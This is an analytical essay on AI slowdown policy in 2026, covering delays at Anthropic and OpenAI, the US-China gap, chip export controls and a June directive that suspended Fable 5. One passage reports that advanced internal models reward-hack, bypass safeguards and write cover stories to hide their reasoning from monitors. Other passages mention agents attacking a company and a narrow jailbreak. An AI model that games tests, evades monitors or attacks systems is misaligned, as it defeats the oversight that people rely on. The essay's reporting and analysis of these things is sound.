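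In November Anthropic promised that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in its own research on making later ones more capable. It calls this an experiment. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, points out that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait for significantly more powerful models, perhaps 60 to 90 days. If a company produced such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15% of the time before the next one, while a wait of 60 to 90 days would cover most or all of it. Even the longer wait would only slow the research, because researchers could still use the previous model.

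### Employees who would never release some models

Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told her that the models had become difficult, and sometimes impossible, to contain or control in tests.

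Her sources gave two main reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include bypassing safeguards. Second, researchers had relied on models to write out their reasoning, so that a monitor could spot a dangerous plan before the model acted on it. But the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the monitor.

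If that is right, tests become less useful just as they become more important. A developer that withholds a model until it passes a safety test needs to know that the model hasn't learned to pass the test without being safe.

The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought the problem was solvable. Some wanted the companies to keep their most advanced models internal and use them to make narrower products for business and science. Others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether, the only proposal that would have removed the dangers of internal use. Keeping the best models internal would also give a few companies tools that nobody else had. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

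An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and mentioned the pretraining delay that Amodei explained six days later.

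In its answer, Anthropic concedes the main objection to treating withholding as a safety measure. It also sets a standard for its own conduct, because it now can't consistently tell the public that a model is nothing to worry about just because it is unreleased.

Mills's two dozen sources are anonymous and make up a tiny part of the staff of two large companies. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic and OpenAI did not deny that they had models they were struggling to make safe, and their behaviour in September and November fits the account.

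### Shareholders, rivals and the companies' defence

Some of the employees feared that their executives would choose profits over safety. Anthropic had given them a new reason to worry five days earlier, when it raised $81 billion in the largest share listing on record. More than 100 people protested outside its offices that day and called for a ban on AI systems that improve themselves. Jacob Coxon, who had left the company in September, spoke to the protesters. According to Nolan, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company.

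Investors didn't obviously object to caution, though. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* relays a report that Anthropic's shares fell below their listing price for the first time on the morning Axios published its article. The shares rose 15.9% in a day when Anthropic announced the training delay on 30 November.

That rise has several possible explanations. Investors may have thought that a company willing to wait six weeks must be comfortably ahead, or that better security would prevent an expensive disaster. They may also have been responding to a rumour that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, though the company had not confirmed it and some experts doubted it. Whatever the explanation, the rise made the company's owners richer, so it is poor evidence that restraint hurts them. Shareholders might feel differently if a competitor launched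 a better model during the delay and took Anthropic's customers.

Competitors probably put more pressure on developers than shareholders do. Anthropic made its February revision in response to competitors, nine months before it had any public shareholders. The companies' best defence is that falling behind would leave them with less to spend on safety work. A short delay that lets a careful developer stay near the front may do more good than a long one that puts it out of business.

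Anthropic and OpenAI can also point out that no law required most of the restraint they showed in 2026. OpenAI stopped using its own best models for 11 days and shelved one it had finished. Anthropic delayed a model even though, by its account, nothing had gone wrong. In his November essay, Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He also supports a law that would let regulators block the training and internal use of dangerous models, which is some evidence that he doesn't plan to use them whatever the risk.

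Zvi, writing on 3 December, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that are hard to see from outside. But he says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or how the company would notice if it couldn't. The promise to stop means little if the company can't tell when it should, especially if models are learning to hide their reasoning.

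The record supports a modest version of the premise. Leading developers will give up some income and a few weeks of progress, particularly after an accident or when they can still sell most of a model. None of the pauses in 2026 tested whether a developer would wait for many months while a competitor sold something better. Six weeks is also a small part of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make a great difference. In January Anthropic will have to decide whether it is satisfied with its progress on safety, and by then its competitors will have had six weeks to catch up.

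## Whether slowing down would give China the lead

When Anthropic delays a model by six weeks, it loses six weeks of its lead over China only if Chinese developers keep their pace. Most people who say the United States can't slow down assume Chinese developers would. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks's version of the argument, that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts."

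ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, argued in December 2026 that Chinese developers would probably slow down too, because they depend so heavily on American work. It compared them to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind another. If this is right, the United States could regulate its own companies without getting China's agreement. The argument relies on estimates of how far behind China is and how much further behind it would be without American models to learn from.

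### How far behind Chinese models are

The best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. For each day, Epoch works out how long ago the best American model was at the level of the best Chinese model then available, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Epoch's data stop in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, by then eight months old.

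The average gap is more reliable than the gap on any one day. The best American score rose by about seven points in the seven months after o3, so one point corresponds to roughly a month of progress. Epoch's margin of error for DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, spans about six points, or roughly half a year of progress.

Epoch also dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk thinks this understates the American lead by about two months, because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

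Newer comparisons give similar results. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Epoch put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. In a discussion at the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire said the joint American and British tests had found Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking.

Others think the gap is much smaller. Soon after the Mythos announcement, Graylin wrote in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that it had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. Much of his evidence concerns price and popularity. For example, four of the six models that customers of one large marketplace used most were Chinese. This shows that Chinese companies compete well for customers, but a cheap model can be popular without being close to the frontier.

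Percentages can also make the gap look smaller than it is. In July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 6%, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model of late 2025 also scored about 6% below the best American one, yet China was about eight months behind.

### How much Chinese developers gain from American work

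The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, used computing power to estimate the American lead. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Based on how models have improved with more computing power in the past, IFP calculated that this advantage alone should put the United States about 13 months ahead. It then estimated that distillation cuts this lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch measured.

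The second estimate is much less certain than the first. IFP based it partly on DeepSeek's published experiments with distilling its own R1 model, and ChinaTalk calls such evidence useful but scarce. *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, an article from *The Economist* in Hindustan Times, reports, for example, that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. That gain is large, but it concerns a small model learning from a much better one. A company already near the frontier has less to learn, and its gain is hard to convert into months.

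The legal journal Just Security also notes that outsiders struggle to measure how much any distillation campaign achieves. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, wants policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they add restrictions. Still, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimated that the gap could almost double without distillation, which is similar to IFP's figure.

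Chinese companies have tried hard to copy American models. In February Anthropic accused three of them of using fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September it was attributing more than 180 million messages over five months to five companies. Moonshot, one of the companies it accused, told Chinese media that its Kimi K3 model had improved because of changes to its architecture, not distillation.

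The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's lag is evidence of copying. Since early 2025 the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the best American ones, which is about how long it might take to distil a model and release the result. But a steady lag could have other causes, such as China starting later and improving at the same speed.

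Followers also benefit in ways other than distillation. Companies that sell training data and practice environments charge the leaders a premium and later sell the same material much more cheaply. Followers can read about methods that have already worked, and spies can steal unpublished ones. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that China gains somewhat more than 6.5 months from American work.

The main rival explanation is that Chinese companies use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek has made important advances in efficiency, and these would continue even if the Americans slowed down. ChinaTalk doubts that such advances explain much of the difference, since companies with more computing power can run more experiments and are more likely to make the advances first. American companies can also adopt China's published methods.

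So the evidence supports half of the build-first argument's first premise. Chinese developers will match today's best American model, probably within a year or so, but how soon they do depends partly on what American companies release.

### Two ways of slowing down

American companies could pace AI development by slowing their work on new models, for example by using less computing power or by limiting how far AI can automate their research. This would use up some of their lead over China. They could instead develop models at the usual speed and wait longer before releasing them, but that isn't pacing.

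Slowing down may shrink the American lead less than people expect, because each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so on IFP's estimate each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. If American companies gave up half their computing power, they would lose one doubling, or a little over three months.

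| American advantage in computing power | Lead without copying | Lead if copying wins back half | Lead if copying wins back 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months | 3.3 months |
| 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months | 0 |

American companies would lose between a quarter and half of their present lead if they gave up half their computing power. If they gave up three-quarters, they would lose at least half of the lead, and perhaps all of it. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, which is consistent with these figures as long as the limits are moderate.

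Ordinary safety work would shrink the American lead by much less, about two weeks if companies used 10% of their computing power for it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly described the effect in November 2025 as so small that even its direction was uncertain.

Limits on automated research are riskier for a country that adopts them alone. If American companies agreed not to let AI speed up their research, while Chinese companies used it to work 50% faster, a seven-month American lead would be gone in 14 months. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the Chinese company MiniMax already claims that one of its models assisted in its own training. Chinese companies would still need chips to test the ideas their models produced, and they have far fewer than American companies do. Even so, a leader that slows down is most likely to be overtaken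 in this case.

### What a six-month delay would do

Longer delays before release have a different effect because they also deprive followers of new models to copy. In ChinaTalk's example, learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months. If American companies held back each model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months' worth of material to learn from, and the balance between the two countries might hardly change.

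Suppose an American company finishes a model on 1 January. Chinese developers can match it seven months after they get access to it, or 13 months after it is finished if they work alone. If the company releases the model immediately, the Chinese equivalent arrives on 1 August. Waiting until 1 July delays the equivalent to 1 February of the next year.

Suppose instead that Chinese developers don't depend on American releases and will match the model on 1 August whatever the American company does. A six-month delay then leaves the model only one month on the market without Chinese competition.

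| Extra delay before release | Chinese equivalent, if developers learn from American releases | Chinese equivalent, if they keep to their own schedule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months after the model is finished, 7 after release | 7 months after the model is finished, 7 after release |
| 3 months | 10 after it is finished, 7 after release | 7 after it is finished, 4 after release |
| 6 months | 13 after it is finished, 7 after release | 7 after it is finished, 1 after release |
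| 12 months | 13 after it is finished, 1 after release | 7 after it is finished, 5 before release |

If Chinese developers learn from releases, a six-month delay does not shorten the United States' public lead and almost doubles its private one. Delaying longer than six months achieves nothing more, because by then Chinese developers could do as well without learning from the release. The actual effect is probably somewhere between the two columns. If the six-month delay held China back by three months, the Chinese equivalent would arrive ten months after the American company finished its model and four months after the release.

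Keeping a model private can lengthen defenders' head start over imitators, but not over a competitor who is building the same thing independently.

However, to slow China, every leading American company would have to wait. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview, for example, Chinese developers could study OpenAI's GPT-5.5 instead. A company that delays alone loses customers to its American competitors and does little to slow China.

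Delays would also cost the whole American industry some income, though ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies would get all of it. The delays would not reduce the harm a model can do before release.

### What would break the example

If China could regularly steal unreleased models, American companies would lose sales by delaying release and gain no time. A long delay also gives thieves longer to steal a model that nobody can buy yet. Anthropic's work on protecting its model weights is therefore necessary for this kind of delay to succeed.

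Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their defences against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting it. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic says early evidence shows distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue.

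If these defences worked, and distillation was China's main source of help, the Chinese equivalent in the example would arrive after about 13 months even if the American company released its model immediately. A six-month delay would then reduce the public lead from 13 months to seven. The United States could wait and still be ahead, but waiting would no longer slow China down.

There are good reasons to expect leaks. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, a copyist may not need the reasoning, because the customer can see each file an AI agent edits and each test it runs, and can use tests to check whether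 the code works. MiniMax, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February, concentrated on this kind of work. Programming is also the skill most closely related to hacking and to automated AI research.

**Independent discoveries.** A Chinese company that invents a better training method can use it no matter how long the Americans wait. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. He said, according to Chinese media, that copying Claude could help ByteDance close the gap but would make it hard to get ahead. According to another report, he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, warned in 2024 that without more originality "China will forever be a follower".

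If other companies follow ByteDance, they may fall further behind at first but later depend less on American releases. A long American delay could encourage them to do so by making imitation less rewarding. The delay might therefore work well in its first year but badly by its third.

IFP's estimate of a 13-month US lead without copying depends on the United States having sixteen times as much computing power as China. If China doubled its computing power while US computing power stayed the same, that lead would fall by about three months. Anthropic wants to prevent this with tighter controls on chips.

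### What chip controls can add

The US government has acted on part of what Anthropic asked for in its paper on 2028. A rule that took effect on 19 November covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies based in China. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue these rentals.

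The restrictions may already be slowing Chinese companies. Zhipu had expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. Someone familiar with Moonshot's work said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Tencent's president has also said its models will take longer to train. Tom's Hardware reports that the overall gap could grow to nine months.

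Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that blocking distillation mainly slows updates to existing models, because developers use the copied material after pretraining to refine particular skills. He said that blocking access to chips slows pretraining, which delays each new generation of models. By his account, the distillation measures could hurt Chinese companies first, and the chip controls later.

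Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* reports IFP's estimate that China gets nearly a quarter of its computing power from remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips. If China lost both, the United States would have about 29 times as much computing power as China, up from 16 times. On IFP's reasoning, that would add just under three months to the American lead. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, but to get 24 months from computing power alone, the United States would need about 170 times as much as China. The lower end of Anthropic's range looks achievable if American companies also stop most copying, but the upper end looks very difficult.

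The calculation treats China's computing power as one pool, but individual companies could suffer much more than the average. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly have large stocks of Nvidia chips. Smaller developers such as Moonshot and Zhipu don't make a profit and have to keep releasing models to attract investors. Some may fail, and others may respond by testing their models less, which would work against the policy's aim of making AI safer.

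Chinese chips could eventually weaken the controls. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can support long training runs. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei on this. But for now, Chinese manufacturers have serious problems. CXMT makes a type of memory that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, and only a fifth of what it produces is usable. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that the software for Chinese chips was also unstable and badly documented, and expected developers to prefer Western chips for at least several more years.

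Graylin objects that the controls encourage China to develop its own chips faster, and that the gap narrowed while the United States was tightening them. China's government does seem to want chip independence, since it has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200 even though Washington approved the sale. But the gap might have closed completely without controls, so the narrowing doesn't show that they are useless. On Epoch's measure, most of the narrowing happened in 2024 and early 2025, and then it stopped.

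### How large a lead is large enough

Amodei's September essay led several research institutes to take up the question. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collected its experts' assessments within two days. In Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), Chan and Elham Tabassi discussed runaway AI and the rivalry with China together. The two are hard to separate because how much of its lead a country should give up for safety depends on what it fears from each.

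Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks anxiety about China, more than any measurement, keeps people from naming a number. Whenever Chinese models are clearly behind, people point to some other Chinese advantage, but she argues that the advantages they usually cite matter little over the length of a slowdown.

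China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it can't turn the extra power into AI without more advanced chips. It trains many excellent researchers, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Its surveillance system collects a lot of data, but developers increasingly need specialised training material that raw data can't replace.

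Opinion about who is ahead can also change quickly. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, Aqib Zakaria said in ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* that everyone in American AI was now "a little bit afraid", although the United States had been pulling ahead in the months before. By late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models were falling behind again. A government that waited until everyone felt the lead was safe would probably never slow down.

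Graylin questions whether being a few months ahead wins anything. He sees no finish line in AI, and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He thinks countries will benefit more from using AI widely in factories, hospitals and schools than from having the best model. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line, but concludes that the United States must stay ahead indefinitely.

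Graylin says the American military can need more than 12 months to approve a new model for its most sensitive work. That delay would erase a seven-month lead in development unless China's army were equally slow, and he thinks it is faster. Slowing development by a few months would therefore affect the military balance less than speeding up approval.

Hacking is an exception because a government's hackers could use a model like Mythos within weeks, so even a short lead could be valuable to an attacker. The United States might reasonably accept a smaller lead in AI generally while taking more care not to fall behind in hacking. Bauschard's complaint that nobody has defined the lead applies here, because a single number of months doesn't separate a lead in hacking from a lead in AI generally.

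### What Chinese companies and officials do

Chinese developers didn't hold back in response to Mythos. In June, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, replied that it "won't take that long". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, expected a Chinese model at the level of Mythos by February 2027, ten months after Anthropic's announcement.

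China's government already has a system for checking models before release. In the same ChinaTalk discussion, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and approved the first products. The process has since become closer to registration, but developers still have to run many tests and submit the results. So it is wrong to claim that Chinese companies face no restrictions and would race ahead of regulated American ones.

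However, the tests deal mostly with political and social content. A model that passes them can still comply with requests to help with a cyberattack, as Kimi K3 did in the joint American and British tests. Sheehan thinks China has built the system it would need to add hacking to its checks, and could do so more smoothly than the United States did in 2026. The more urgent question is whether it will do so before a Chinese company releases a model like Mythos, since Chinese developers usually publish their models' weights.

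Some Chinese companies are becoming less open. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, is available only through an API, according to Epoch's data, though the company published the weights of a smaller model two months earlier. Graylin says Alibaba has been debating whether openness is worth the lost revenue. Closed models would be easier to withhold, but a company that keeps its weights private to charge for access hasn't necessarily become more careful.

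Chinese commentators mostly describe the American slowdown as a way of holding China back. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, relays interviews by the *Global Times*, which the Chinese Communist Party controls. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told the paper that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of a Chinese trade association, called the talk of danger an excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. A memo from Fudan University (2026) had already accused Washington of trying to keep access to advanced AI in line with American interests.

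This interpretation benefits both newspapers' governments, but part of it is correct. Amodei openly wants to keep China behind. If ChinaTalk is right about release delays, a slowdown combined with chip controls could even leave the United States further ahead. Ma's claim that no company would slow down looks weaker after the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn.

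## How the race argument is used for and against regulation

People with opposing views on AI policy often start from the same premise, that the United States must stay ahead of China. Which policy the premise supports depends on what they think threatens the American lead.

| Policy | What its supporters think threatens the lead | Where the reasoning can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer rules at home | Rules that slow American companies | A rule may cost very little time |
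| Controls on chips, models and foreign access | Chinese use of American technology | China may find a substitute, or the control may hurt Americans and their allies more |
| Binding safety rules | American AI that nobody controls or that thieves can steal | A rule may not prevent the accident, and foreign developers needn't follow it |

A government can combine these policies. In 2026 the Trump administration fought state safety laws, restricted Chinese access to American chips and, for 18 days, barred foreigners from using two American models.

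### Fewer rules at home

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race". In a statement at the front of the plan, which the blogger Chiang reproduces, Trump calls "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Supporters of fewer rules argue that companies spend time and staff on compliance instead of on better models, so each new rule helps China catch up.

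Trump used this reasoning on 21 May 2026, when he refused to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity hours before the planned signing. He didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to binarybreakaway (2026), in *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*. The lobbying firm BGR notes in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns about the draft. Trump signed a scaled-back version on 2 June.

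The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of this is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that a president alone can't override state laws. Congress had already refused to override them in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

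In early 2026, Utah's legislature considered one such law, HB 286, which would have required developers of the largest models to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the state senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a state senator.

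HB 286 would have reduced the United States' lead very little. A developer could have published a plan and reported incidents without delaying a release or a training run. Even a company that used a tenth of its computing power for safety would lose only about two weeks, and the bill required much less than that.

A better argument is that many small rules add up. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, an estimate that depends on the association's own assumptions. Faster adoption also isn't the same as a lead in building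 the most capable models.

Supporters of state laws also talk about a race, though they usually mean a race between companies. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, argued that it could stop the AI industry's "race to the bottom" by countering the incentives to release dangerous models, according to Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve*. A common rule weakens those incentives because no company loses customers to a rival by obeying it. The argument works best when the rule covers every serious competitor, which a state can achieve only if they would all rather comply than give up their customers there.

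Congress has passed one law that fits the case for fewer rules much better. On 3 December Trump signed a bill to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, and presented it as a way to compete with China (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). The administration expects it to allow more data centres. Computing power accounts for much of the American lead, so faster construction could plausibly extend that lead. The law doesn't regulate how developers test or release models, so someone could support both it and strict safety rules.

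### Keeping chips from China

By early December Congress was also close to restricting chip exports. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval party leaders needed to add three bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China, for at least 18 months, of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad, and the Match Act would restrict sales of chip-making machines. None of these was law yet, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

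These bills wouldn't require an American developer to withhold, test or delay anything. If the bills slowed Chinese companies, American companies would have more time, but they could use it to build their next models faster.

Export controls also depend on the officials who grant exceptions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200 chip to China. The department that approved these sales was also responsible for keeping advanced chips from China, under a president who wanted both an American lead and Chinese customers for Nvidia.

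In June the Commerce Department tried something new and applied export controls to a model.

### The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The order Trump signed on 2 June set up a voluntary process for reviewing models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers of such models could then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before release.

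Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later, before those 60 days were up. Amazon researchers found a way round some of the model's safeguards, and their report reached the government. On 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received an export control directive requiring it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff.

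Export controls can apply inside the US because US law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export. The directive was the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. It didn't cover American users. But the trade site GovConWire reports that Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

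Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had sent no written details and had described only a narrow jailbreak. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Defenders make such requests every day, so they are hard to block without making the model less useful.

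Anthropic distinguished such narrow jailbreaks from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. It said testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, and that all models in the industry are vulnerable to narrow ones. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model. This is a good objection to the standard the government seemed to be using. But only Anthropic's side of the evidence was public, so outsiders couldn't tell whether officials knew of something worse.

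The company obeyed the directive. It also repeated that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It therefore accepted that the government could overrule its judgement about its own model, but wanted Congress to define when the government could do so.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. Fable returned the next day.

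Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to future frontier models and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks and a shared plan for responding to them. The company presented these as its own commitments, and it isn't clear which of them, if any, the Commerce Department had demanded. Either way, Anthropic had a strong reason to agree, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors would worry about a company whose main product the government could switch off.

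### When a government does the withholding

A government can withhold a model against its developer's wishes. Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable off the market, according to a Politico report that Bove cites, but it couldn't refuse the directive. The government also loses no sales by acting, so it avoids the main weakness of restraint by companies. But it can have other motives, and the directive followed Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon over military use of Claude.

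The June directive also divided users by nationality, whereas in April Anthropic had favoured defenders. The directive would have cut off a Canadian repairing open-source software but not an American criminal. Once Anthropic had turned both models off, the defenders lost Mythos 5 too and had to work with other tools for two weeks, which set them back instead of giving them a head start.

The directive's ban on foreign staff limited use of the models inside Anthropic, which the company's own decision in April had not done. But it was a strange way to limit internal use, because American employees could still use the models and Anthropic could keep training the next one.

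This power weakens the build-first argument about companies, because the government could withhold a careless American company's model no matter which company built one first. But the government would have to judge the danger correctly and act in time, and Fable was on sale for three days before the directive. The power doesn't affect the argument about countries, because the Commerce Department can't withhold a model built in Beijing.

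### Whether this is licensing without a law

A licensing system requires a company to get official approval before it sells a product. The United States has no such system for AI, and Trump's June order expressly disclaims any authority to create one, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

Government review is voluntary, but developers that have watched the government take a competitor's model off the market have reason to behave as though they need a licence. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, the German broadcaster DW reports. When the controls on Anthropic ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable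 5 and Mythos 5*. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for 30 days of government access.

But Anthropic released Fable without a licence, and the government restricted it afterwards using its existing export powers, so "licensing" is the wrong word for what happened in June. The government has shown that it can force a recall without publishing the standard it applies.

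Developers might prefer a licensing system, because applicants normally know the criteria and can appeal a refusal. Anthropic worked with the US government for weeks to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but still lost the model three days after it. Secrecy also prevents the public from seeing whether officials are too lenient or are favouring particular companies. On 9 September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish the review framework, which the government had kept confidential (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)).

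The review gives the government access to a model before its release, so a developer that withholds a model altogether may never have to show it to anyone. If release becomes risky and unpredictable, companies have one more reason to keep their strongest models for internal use. The classified test measures hacking, so a model dangerous only in biology might not count as a covered model.

### Safety rules as a security measure

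Supporters of binding rules can also argue from national security. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, without help from China. A thief who copied an American model's weights could give a rival the lead in an afternoon. On this view, a badly secured or badly controlled American model threatens the United States much as a foreign weapon does.

Competition is one reason companies may not deal with security problems themselves. If the law makes every American developer spend months on security, none falls behind the others. The country gives up some of its lead over China, but gets models that are harder to steal and less likely to attack its own hospitals and banks.

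The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, comes closest to this. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to carry out safety assessments, undergo independent audits and report incidents. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

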